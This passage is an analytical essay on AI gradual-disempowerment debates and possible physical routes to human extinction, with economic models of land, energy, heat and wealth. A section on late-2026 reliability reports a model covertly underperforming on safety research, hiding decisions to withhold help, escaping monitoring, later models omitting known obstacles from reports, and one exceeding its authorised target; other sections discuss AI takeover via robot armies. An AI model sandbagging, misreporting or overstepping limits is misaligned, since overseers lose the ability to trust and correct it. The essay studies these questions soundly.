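Rohin Shah concluded that Critch's story and Christiano's 2021 story both rely on bad alignment and bad coordination. If people fixed either one, he thought, neither story would remain very plausible. Critch agreed with this. The four combinations look roughly like this:

| | People can agree on limits and enforce them | People can't agree |
|---|---|---|
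| AI systems serve their users well | Governments hear the warnings and act on them | Critch fears a slow loss of control; Christiano and Shulman expect the systems to help people agree |
| AI systems drift from what users want | People can withdraw the systems, if they notice in time | Both sides see a serious danger of catastrophe |

The main question is whether the situation in the top right-hand cell could last. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk, because loyal systems would help people out of that situation. Critch thought it would instead get worse, as competition led people to accept systems that served them less and less well.

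Another commenter suggested that the dispute might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could correct the software in a couple of days, then competition is the problem when a board skips the correction. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the developers haven't really solved alignment, and it isn't surprising that boards give up.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what researchers should do. Critch expected companies to make their systems reliable enough to give each owner an advantage, since they have a strong incentive to, but not reliable enough to keep the whole world economy safe for people. He therefore wanted more researchers to work on bargaining and shared rules. Christiano thought work on alignment was the easiest way to make progress. He also found Critch's position inconsistent, because Critch expected the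 systems to give their owners an advantage, yet the owners in the story adopt software that ends up paying them nothing.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on OpenAI's website that the company would keep looking for technical solutions to alignment, but that "broader interventions are required".

### Loyal to whom?

Kulveit and colleagues revived the argument in 2025, claiming that people could lose their influence even if developers solved alignment. One critic replied in the comments on their paper that the problem wouldn't be existential if each person had an AI system aligned with them. He granted that people would be in trouble if every system instead served something like a charity's mission statement.

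Defenders of the paper expect many AI systems to serve institutions, which they think are much less aligned with people than they appear. One defender imagined a citizen asking a wise and honest assistant whether humanity is losing its influence. The assistant says that it is, and that only a massive reform of the government would help. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the government's own AI systems are watching, so it offers mental health advice instead.

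The joke shows that Shulman's argument assumes a warning will reach someone able and willing to act on it. A president who is warned that she will die has the power and the motive to prevent it. But if a citizen is warned that his vote will soon have no effect, he has a motive to act without the power to do so, and the president may not mind.

One commenter proposed building AI as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than like servants carrying him in a sedan chair. On this view, the user would become more capable himself and would have no separate agent to lose control to. The commenter admitted that this is still a concept, far from a technical plan.

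One of the 2025 paper's authors replied that even perfectly loyal personal representatives might fail to solve collective problems, though he wasn't certain. He thought this depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. His example was neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a deal that people had missed, but they might also race to make threats they can't take back, or reject a complicated power-sharing treaty because its terms might slowly weaken their side.

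Better technology can make an agreement easier to reach and also help to undermine it, as it did in arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Satellites made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible, because each side could use them to count the other's missile launchers. But engineers had also learned to put several warheads on one missile. Satellites couldn't count these warheads and the agreement didn't limit them, and both sides went on to deploy thousands more.

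*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about the timing. It argues that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it starts to unfold, and that they could use powerful AI to respond as long as it isn't severely misaligned. Everyone would also have a very strong incentive to stop a process that threatened to disempower every human being. This is much the same as Shulman's argument, and it also depends on people recognising the danger while they can still act.

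### Can good values win a competition?

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks people often confuse two problems that could remain after alignment, namely that people might not be competitive as workers and that their values might not be competitive. He gives the example of a security guard who protects somebody's children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Similarly, machines could do all the work in the world while human values directed them, so human values could be competitive even if human workers weren't.

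The first problem is competition that leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative, as in an arms race. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this problem, since nobody wants the outcome and better technology may make agreements easier. The ten boards and the companies around the reservoir face this problem.

The other problem arises when good values are a handicap. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is roughly that they aren't, because somebody with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources, and then use the resources differently. Carlsmith suspects that this is false in important ways. His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything wouldn't copy that strategy, and it couldn't negotiate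 with the locust, because the locust likes things as they are.

Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering. They may have fragile human bodies to protect and may lose time thinking about whether they are doing the right thing.

His distinction raises a problem for Critch's story about the two cultures. Critch treats the rise of the efficient group as a failure to bargain. But if its members want only growth, other people have nothing to offer them and would have to stop them by force. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful. This also frightens him, because a government strong enough to do it could become totalitarian or halt all progress.

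Carlsmith is mainly concerned with the very long run. In the next few decades, the great powers Shulman describes would start with nearly all the weapons and computing power, so a small group that cared only about growth could become dangerous only if they protected it or failed to pay attention to it. Critch's scenario depends on them not paying attention.

### How reliable are AI systems in late 2026?

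Researchers disagree about how close they are to building the loyal systems that Christiano and Shulman had in mind. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, but the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. Its researchers gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version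 and 16% in the capability version. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about work that looks risky, such as training a model to evade monitoring. When the researchers left out every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points. But even if caution explains the gap, a loyal assistant with doubts would have refused openly.

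The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the training stage where developers reward a model for high-scoring results. In some tests, one automated grader gave quiet underperformance higher scores than either open refusal or finished work, though OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap to grow.

In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests for capabilities research in everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Astra may have withheld help more often than this, because it usually underperformed without writing down a decision to do so. OpenAI's monitoring software mostly missed the behaviour. Staff noticed because a project that had been stuck for days moved quickly once they switched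 to another model.

OpenAI has caught and repaired other faults. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for long periods, that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole runs of work, and then restored limited access. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found that AI systems could devise training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, all of which existing benchmarks could measure.

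Commercial pressure doesn't always decide which models are released. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done. The models OpenAI released in November did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the company's own assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

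So developers do correct errors, as Christiano would expect, but some faults get past their checks for a while, and reporting has recently become less honest in one respect. This matters for Shulman's argument because an adviser could avoid every blatant lie and still leave out the obstacle that would make a treaty fail. OpenAI's staff discovered Astra's fault by giving the same work to a different model. A government could check its advisers the same way if it had several that didn't share the same faults.

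## By what physical routes could people without control die out?

If the loyal advisers and the treaties fail and people permanently lose actual control, about eight billion of them would still be alive, spread across every inhabited continent. Few writers explain how all of them would die. Chin (2025) complained in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that most warnings about AI and extinction lack concrete steps from present systems to the catastrophe.

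### Could the machines carry on alone?

Automated industry could kill everyone slowly, by taking their land or heating the planet, only if it kept running as people died out. Today it would stop, and AI Impacts points out that an AI system that killed everyone in a society like ours would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants. A sudden disaster such as an engineered plague could kill the last person even if every machine stopped a week later.

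In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans had died. It would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, build buildings and power stations, and maintain all of this. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly couldn't do this yet, but she thought they might within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

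Most of a self-sufficient machine economy would be ordinary heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American government data on what 398 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with current manufacturing methods. In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up about 20% of output and machinery 17%, while robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Such an economy could double about every one to two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that growth this fast hasn't happened before because a shortage of human workers eventually limited what additional machines could produce.

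An automated economy might be able to finance its own further automation before it could operate without human workers such as electricians. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which income from capital and artificial labour can finance further automation without any savings from wages.

Robots are the most obvious gap. About 7,000 humanoid robots were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, and many went to researchers or to companies collecting training data. Factories, meanwhile, installed 542,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Sales of humanoids are rising fast, though counts differ.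 For the first half of 2026, Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) gives more than 22,000, while Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives more than 40,000 for China alone.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI self-sufficiency to take much longer than Cotra does. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median of 50 years. He argued that robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human ones, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week isn't worth buying. He also thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replied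 that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that robots mainly lack good enough brains, which are improving quickly.

Lee thinks going from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots would take 10 to 20 years. Reuters quotes a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments kept growing at that rate, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in 2036, close to Cotra's date. But this assumes every robot is capable and still working, which Lee doubts.

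Machines may depend on some human workers for a long time. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI systems first directing human workers and only later replacing them with robots. Lee could imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions from software, but thought it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when a robot gets stuck, for example at a mine in Chile. Cotra thought thousands might be enough. If the economy needed ten million workers, that would be a reason to keep those workers alive, but not to feed the other eight billion people.

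### Would society hold together for long enough?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI advances without interruption while human society decays. Jedlička argues that in both scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and people barely resist. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The professionals whom AI threatens may be better placed to organise than those workers were, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. People might even halt the technology before it arrives, because they expect it.

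This objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh than against Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh describes manipulation, cyberattacks and economic shocks that accumulate until society collapses. Chip plants need steady power and chemicals from several countries, so a collapse before AI became self-sufficient would stop AI too. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that may thrive while people lose their place in it, so nobody would have an economic reason to stop making chips.

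Resistance could interrupt their scenario too, but its timing matters. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The machine-breakers lost, even though the soldiers were human and could have changed sides. A later revolt might face automated police that can't. Jedlička concedes that suppressed unrest can entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolution broke out.

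Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under American, European and Chinese rules. This may be a more useful part of the critique for thinking about extinction, because anything that kills everyone has to reach even the people in the country that adopted AI last and trusted it least.

### Being outbid for land and food

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that human numbers grow until scarce food stops them. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, applies the same reasoning to people and machines together. Both use up resources to maintain themselves, and both multiply if they get more than they need. In his simplest example, the economy's output is

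*Y* = *T*^α × (*H* + *M*)^(1 − α),

where *T* is a fixed supply of something like land, *H* and *M* are the work that people and machines do, measured in the same units, and α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land.

Suppose land's share of output, α, is one third, and machines multiply until a thousand times as much work is done as before. Output and rents then rise a hundredfold, but the wage for a given amount of work falls to a tenth of what it was, because so much more work is done on the same land. Families that live on rent become very rich, but those that live on wages may be unable to afford food.

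Korinek finds that as machines become ever more productive, the human population falls towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: people own everything, including the machines; machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume; or some human work remains essential for something the machines need. He also argues that an economy doesn't need human customers, since machines could produce solely for other machines.

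The model shows what competition would do if nothing else intervened, since it leaves out governments, charities and laws against eviction. "Towards zero" means a decline that continues indefinitely, and the model gives no date.

Comparing wheat with solar power, in round American figures, gives a rough idea of how much machines could bid for farmland. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, which sells for $700 at $200 a tonne. A hectare of solar farm generates about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, which sells for $40,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, or 57 times as much.

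Those are gross revenues, so the comparison overstates solar power's advantage. Building the solar farm costs over half a million dollars per hectare, and most of the revenue goes to pay for it. Even so, solar companies commonly offer landowners several times the rent a wheat farmer would pay.

Wheat fields survive mainly because people want a limited amount of electricity. Solar farms could supply all the electricity the United States uses from an area less than 3% the size of its cropland, and much of that area could be desert or rooftops. Planning rules also protect some farmland from development. American states generally tax farmland on its value for farming, so a rise in its value to a power company doesn't raise the tax and force farmers to sell. And if wheat became scarce, its price would rise until growing it paid better than generating electricity.

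The limit on demand would be the first protection to fail. If the economy doubled every two years and its use of solar power kept pace, the panels would cover as much land as all American cropland in about a decade. People would then have to rely on higher food prices to keep land in farming. One hectare of wheat provides enough calories for about 13 people. To match $40,000 a hectare, each of them would have to pay about $3,100 a year for wheat alone. Someone with a good income from shares could afford that, but hundreds of millions of people now live on less than $1,100 a year. The real price would be lower as long as panels cost money, though automated factories could make them very cheap.

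High prices could starve much of humanity and still leave survivors. A farmer who owns her field doesn't need to outbid anyone, because she can keep it and eat what she grows. For this route to kill everyone, all such people would have to sell their land, lose it to debts or taxes, or have it taken from them. A law against selling the last farmland would protect them as long as somebody enforced it.

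### When nobody makes what people need

People could also have land and money but find nobody selling what they need. Kulveit and colleagues describe an absolute disempowerment in which goods that only people use become expensive and then unavailable.

Manufacturers could stop making a medicine even while thousands of people still want it and can pay something for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insulin plant costs $100 million a year to run and serves a million patients, who each pay $100 a year. If only 10,000 of them can still pay, the price rises to $10,000 each. Some of them will then drop out, which raises the price for the rest, and the plant eventually closes.

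Losing fertiliser would affect far more people. Roughly half of humanity eats food that could not be grown without factory-made nitrogen fertiliser, so billions might starve if production ended and nothing replaced it. The other half would have a better chance of surviving. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and drive strangers away, buy nothing and might not be affected by the end of world trade.

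If automated companies stopped making fertiliser, most people would try to replace it. Those who still had land, fuel and tools could make their own and trade it with one another, though less efficiently than before. They would fail only if they had forgotten how to make it or if machines had already taken the materials. Losing suppliers could kill very large numbers of people during the transition, particularly in cities, but it could hardly kill everyone unless people also lost the means to produce things themselves.

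### Pollution and heat

The managers and workers of companies that pollute rivers have a reason to limit the damage, because they need clean water too. An automated industry has no managers or workers who need it. Most pollution stays near its source and people can move away from it, so only something that spreads through the whole atmosphere or ocean could threaten everyone. Chlorofluorocarbons spread worldwide and were destroying the ozone layer when governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. People without actual control might identify such a chemical but be unable to get it banned.

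In the production web scenario, even oxygen eventually runs out. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use well under 1% of the oxygen in the air, so ordinary burning couldn't cause this. Carbon dioxide would become dangerous sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fourfold industrial expansion with present methods would largely exhaust the world's oil, and warns that burning coal on the scale needed would be catastrophic for the climate.

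Energy that releases no carbon dioxide still ends up as heat. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, as *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) notes, which comes to roughly 122,000 terawatts. Human energy use would have to grow about 60-fold to equal 1% of that. The time this takes depends on the yearly growth rate *g*:

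*t* = ln(61) / ln(1 + *g*).

It takes about 140 years at 3% annual growth and 16 years at 30%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes growth above 30% a year as possible under full automation.

By then, the heat alone would have warmed Earth by about 0.7 °C. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) finds 7 °C of warming at 12,000 terawatts and 12 °C at 22,000, if nothing else about the climate changes, and the 0.7 °C figure is scaled down from that. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. With feedbacks like this, the eventual warming from 1,220 terawatts might be nearly 2 °C, on top of whatever carbon dioxide had caused. That would be harmful but nowhere near enough to kill everyone.

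After about 24 years of 30% annual growth, energy use would be high enough to warm the planet by 7 °C, and after about 27 years, by 12 °C. At 12 °C of warming, heat and humidity together would at times kill healthy people outdoors in most of the places where people now live. Some could survive near the poles, on high ground or in cooled buildings. Killing them too would take further warming or the loss of their power supply. Machines also need cooling, so there would be a reason to limit warming even in an automated economy, but perhaps not to a temperature people could bear.

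Solar power would add less heat, because panels mostly turn sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway into electricity and then heat. They add heat only where they are darker than the ground they cover, as in a pale desert. But at the output of the American solar farms above, generating 1,220 terawatts of electricity would take nearly 11 billion hectares of panels, over 70% of all the land on Earth. So an economy of this size would either heat the planet with fusion or other nuclear power or cover most of the land with panels, unless it used the oceans.

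Solar power does not permit endless growth in energy use either. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) conclude that if energy use kept growing by about 1% a year, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from starlight or fuel.

Moving industry into space would avoid both problems. Machines don't need air or farmland, and *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a machine-run industry beyond Earth as technically conceivable. However, it would probably depend on Earth's factories, energy and equipment for most of its construction. With growth of 30% a year, the dangerous decades on Earth could arrive before much industry existed elsewhere. Energy use may also grow more slowly than the economy, as it has in many rich countries, and a shortage of materials or a political decision could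 end the growth. The heat route requires that none of this happens for about 25 years, and that nobody able to stop the growth wants to.

### War, and who commands the armies

A farmer who refuses to sell her field relies on the police to keep trespassers off it. A shareholder relies on them in the same way to protect his dividends, and a town to protect its rights to a river. Carl Shulman warned in 2019 that *What failure looks like* sounded too gentle, because in the future it described, any effective army would be robotic. AI systems with bad goals could use such armies to take everything people owned, even if people objected.

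Christiano agreed that he had left the end state unclear, and that even "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he thought the failure would come before robots could defeat a united humanity, since AI would have easier ways to win than a clean war. He also expected developers to build systems that avoid killing people in any obvious way, even if they couldn't get those systems to pursue what people really want. In his view, the danger of AI killing everyone comes from systems that acquire their own goals during training.

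If Shulman is right, the economic routes to extinction depend on force at some point. Prices can make food unaffordable, but hungry people don't usually respect property rights. In past famines, soldiers guarded grain from starving people, and rulers had to worry that the soldiers might disobey. When the guards are machines, whoever or whatever commands them decides who keeps the land.

Automated states or companies might also fight each other, with people as bystanders. Their targets would be factories, power stations and data centres, many of them near cities. Such a war could kill billions, and soot from a large nuclear war could ruin harvests across the world. But some people would probably survive in places such as New Zealand, which are far from the targets and grow more food than their people eat.

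Killing the survivors would take a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a set of engineered diseases, or a victor that hunted people down. A human government has good reason not to release a plague, because its own soldiers and families would catch it. A self-sufficient machine state would have no population to protect, and its army would be immune, but it would still need a reason to use such a weapon. A disease would be useless against another machine state, so releasing one would make sense only against a side that still depended on people, or against people who were themselves an obstacle.

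AI systems might take over some countries and not others. Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems and their robot armies have taken over the United States and China, while Japan's robots still obey the Japanese. If the AI-controlled and human-controlled states were evenly matched, they might coexist indefinitely. Humanity would have lost most of the world but would still have over a hundred million people and an army to defend them. War leads to extinction only if every such refuge falls, or if one weapon reaches them all.

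### Falling births

Humanity could also die out without anybody dying early. If housing and schooling become very expensive, couples may decide to have one child or none, long before anyone goes hungry. Jedlička notes that some people may come to prefer the company of AI systems to human relationships, which could also lead them to have fewer children.

Births have already fallen a long way in some countries. At 2023 rates, South Korean women would have an average of 0.72 children each, while a population needs about 2.1 to stay stable. If the whole world permanently had South Korea's birth rate, each generation would be about a third the size of the last. Eight billion people would shrink to fewer than a thousand in 15 generations, or about 450 years.

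That is a long time for nobody to change their behavior, and some groups already have far more children than average. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate, which they couldn't sustain, there would be eight billion of them in less than 300 years. Groups like this make up a growing share of any population in which other people have few children. So low birth rates could end humanity only if all these groups also stopped having enough children, or became unable to.

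A chemical that made everyone infertile would work faster, though Sienicki and Sienicki rightly distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction. The last generation could live for another 80 years or more, and it would have that time to find a treatment if it still had laboratories and could decide what they worked on.

Population decline is more dangerous in combination with the other routes. A single epidemic or drought could kill everyone in a group of a few thousand people living in one valley, while a population of eight billion would survive it. The groups with the most children may also be the most exposed to competition for land. Amish parents traditionally try to set their children up on farms, and they already struggle to do so in parts of Pennsylvania, where they compete only with other farmers and people who want to build houses.

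## Would anyone pay the cost of keeping people alive?

Somebody with enough money and a reliable army could block most routes to extinction by buying food for people who can't afford it and guarding the land that grows it. If machines made the world enormously rich, this might cost a tiny fraction of what they produced. Many people doubt that losing control would lead to extinction, because even rulers who cared very little about people could easily afford to keep them alive.

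### What eight billion people cost

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the line for extreme poverty at $3 per person per day. This is roughly the median of 23 low-income countries' own poverty lines, and typically covers basic food, clothing and shelter. The unit is the 2021 international dollar, which buys in any country about what a dollar bought in the United States in 2021. Keeping everyone at this very low standard would cost

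8.2 billion × $3 × 365 ≈ $9 trillion a year.

World output in 2025 was about $180 trillion in the same units, so the bill would be 5% of it. If the economy grew 100-fold and the bill stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.05%, like a household with an income of $80,000 giving away $40 a year. At 30% annual growth, the economy would grow 100-fold in less than 18 years.

A somewhat better life would also be affordable. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, low-income economies had 8% of the world's people in 2021 and produced 1% of its output. Giving everyone what those economies produce per person would therefore take roughly an eighth of world output today, and about 0.13% if output grew 100-fold.

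Preventing extinction would cost far less than keeping everyone alive. Supporting a million people at $3 a day would cost $1.1 billion a year, which several people alive today could pay for decades from their own fortunes.

### Why the price might rise

These calculations assume that $3 will still buy what it buys now. In the example above, where wheat competes with solar panels for land, one person's wheat costs about $3,100 a year, or $8.50 a day. Wheat for everyone would then cost $25 trillion a year, about 14% of today's output. But after 100-fold growth, that would be only 0.14% of output, so a single jump in the price of food wouldn't make people expensive to keep alive.

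Growth would not make keeping people alive cheaper relative to output if the price of land kept rising with the economy. In Korinek's model, landowners receive the same share of output however large output becomes. Growing wheat for 8.2 billion people takes about 630 million hectares, or a little over 4% of the world's land. If landowners receive a third of output and all land is equally valuable, that land costs 1.4% of output now and would cost the same small share if the economy were a thousand times as large.

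People are cheap to feed, but keeping the whole planet habitable for them could cost much more. If machines could use 22,000 terawatts, enough to dangerously overheat the planet, limiting them to 1,220 to protect people would mean giving up about 94% of the energy available to them on Earth. Moving industry into space or people into cooled buildings would be cheaper.

### Would generous owners fall behind?

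Even a small cost could matter if competition gradually eliminated everyone who paid it. In his argument with Critch about the production web, Christiano imagined that the average owner of capital reinvests 99% of their income, while a humane owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He said the humane owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

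In the simplest model, everyone earns the same return, and an owner's wealth grows in proportion to the share of income they reinvest. If the humane owner reinvests a share *s*, the average owner reinvests *S*, and the economy grows by a factor of *G*, then the humane owner keeps

*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

of their original share. With Christiano's numbers, this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%. His "about half" therefore overstates the loss in this model. If owners instead spend out of their whole wealth once in every doubling, the figure is 58%, which is closer to his.

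The result depends heavily on how much the humane owner spends:

| The humane owner reinvests | Share kept after 100-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 75% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Humane owners would have to spend about 7.5 percentage points more of their income than others do, throughout 10,000-fold growth, to lose half their share. An owner who reinvested only half their income would end up about 100 times as rich but with almost no influence.

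A bill of a fixed amount reduces the owners' share of capital much less than one that takes a fixed percentage of their income. Suppose humane owners hold all the capital and the bill starts at 5% of their income. They could set aside 5% of their capital, pay the bill from its returns forever, and reinvest the returns on the rest like everyone else. Their share would fall to 95% and stay there. If the bill rose with the economy, as farmland rent does in Korinek's model, their share would keep falling. But if the bill were 1.4% of their income, they would still hold 88% of the capital after 10,000-fold growth.

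Whether humane owners could feed everyone also depends on how much they own at the start. If they held only 5% of the world's capital, feeding everyone would at first take their entire income. It would take about 1% once their income had grown 100-fold, but most people would need food before then.

For the very long run, Christiano relied on a 2012 essay by Shulman. Shulman imagined two civilisations starting to colonise the universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with happy lives, while the "Locusts", like Carlsmith's, only want to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast, because their probes would need to carry only a few extra instructions for creating happy lives later. These might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, which would put the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion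 light years. The delay couldn't keep growing forever, because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies can ever be reached.

The economist Robin Hanson commented that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience.

Shulman's argument gives more reason to think that good values could survive than that people could. The Eudaimonians avoid falling behind by waiting until the competition is over to create happy lives. People who are already alive can't wait a billion years to eat, so whoever wants to save them has to spend resources on them during the competition.

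Christiano's model also assumes that owners keep what they own. He noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than in his example, and that people lose property even faster in wars. He thought competition would be most likely to do harm through war, or through a race into space without secure property rights. His argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that peaceful competition will slowly eliminate kindness, but it doesn't apply if an army seizes the owners' property.

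### Small bills that nobody pays

The world already doesn't pay the much smaller cost of ending most extreme poverty. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate that payments of $170 billion a year could reduce the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1%. This is 5.5 times the income the poor lack, because programmes can't tell precisely who is poor. Doing the same worldwide would cost about 0.3% of global output, or roughly $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

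Nobody has paid to end extreme poverty. The World Bank's *Poverty* page counts 811 million people in extreme poverty in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990, and attributes most of the decline to economic growth in East and South Asia. Most of those who escaped poverty did so because their own work became more valuable, which could not happen under full automation. Progress has stalled, and without faster growth the World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today.

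This is good evidence that rich people and governments can leave a cheap problem unsolved for decades, but weaker evidence that they would let everyone die. Most of the 811 million have some income or grow some food. When famine threatens to kill them, other countries often send help, though it may arrive late and fall short. Governments might also pay more willingly if their own voters were hungry, at least while those voters could still vote them out.

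Whether anyone would pay to keep people alive depends on who holds power once people's work is worthless. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that people who couldn't find work would lose most other kinds of influence too. People now get what they want by earning wages, investing, persuading others and forming alliances. If AI systems could do every job better than people, they would probably also be better at investing and politics. Grace thinks losing jobs alone would cause enormous upheaval but probably not extinction. If people also lost their other kinds of influence, they would keep only as much power as whoever was in control chose to give them.

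Grace is mainly thinking of AI agents with aims of their own. If the systems served their owners instead, people would decide whether to keep the unemployed alive, and many of them would have unemployed friends and relatives. She makes a strong case that people would become dependent, but not that those they depended on would let them die. She accepts that AI systems that cared about people in the right way could leave them unemployed but alive.

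One reason for optimism is that Christiano wrote in 2013 that he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. One of his premises was that each generation's values guide how it creates the next. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critical reply, concludes that so many unknown factors interact that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future. Christiano's premise is also least secure if people have lost control, because they might not shape what comes after them.

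### The price of survival and the price of control

Critch accepted that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when organisations that cared only about power might quickly outgrow the rest.

Savings rates don't capture this worry, because some precautions slow growth itself. Suppose two companies start out the same size. The careful one waits for human approval and doubles in size every two years, while the reckless one doubles every year. After ten years, the careful company has grown 32-fold and the reckless one 1,024-fold, leaving the careful company about 3% as large as its rival. Paying to feed people would set a company back much less. The reckless company might then buy up land or pay for an army before growth had made people cheap to support.

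The careful company could instead stop waiting for approval but keep feeding people. Christiano's reply to Critch's story implies that it would then grow almost as fast as its rival. But its shareholders would have to trust the software to keep paying them for decades after they stopped supervising it. Competition could therefore push people to give up control even where it gave nobody a reason to let people die.

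### People who accept replacement

Critch's later explanation of why nobody might keep people alive relies less on competition. In 2024 he wrote that some influential people would accept human extinction because they held a view he called successionism, that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy with less and less room for humans, and to gain power from it until they too died and AI systems replaced them.

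The argument that loyal AI systems would save their users doesn't apply to successionists. A system could faithfully serve someone who didn't care whether humanity survived, or even whether they survived themselves. Critch also thought that successionists could work together without agreeing on their reasons or telling anyone what they were.

He estimated from conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. This matters because developers have unusual influence over the technology, but the estimate doesn't come from a survey. Somebody who tells a colleague that humanity doesn't deserve to survive may also feel differently when their own children are in danger.

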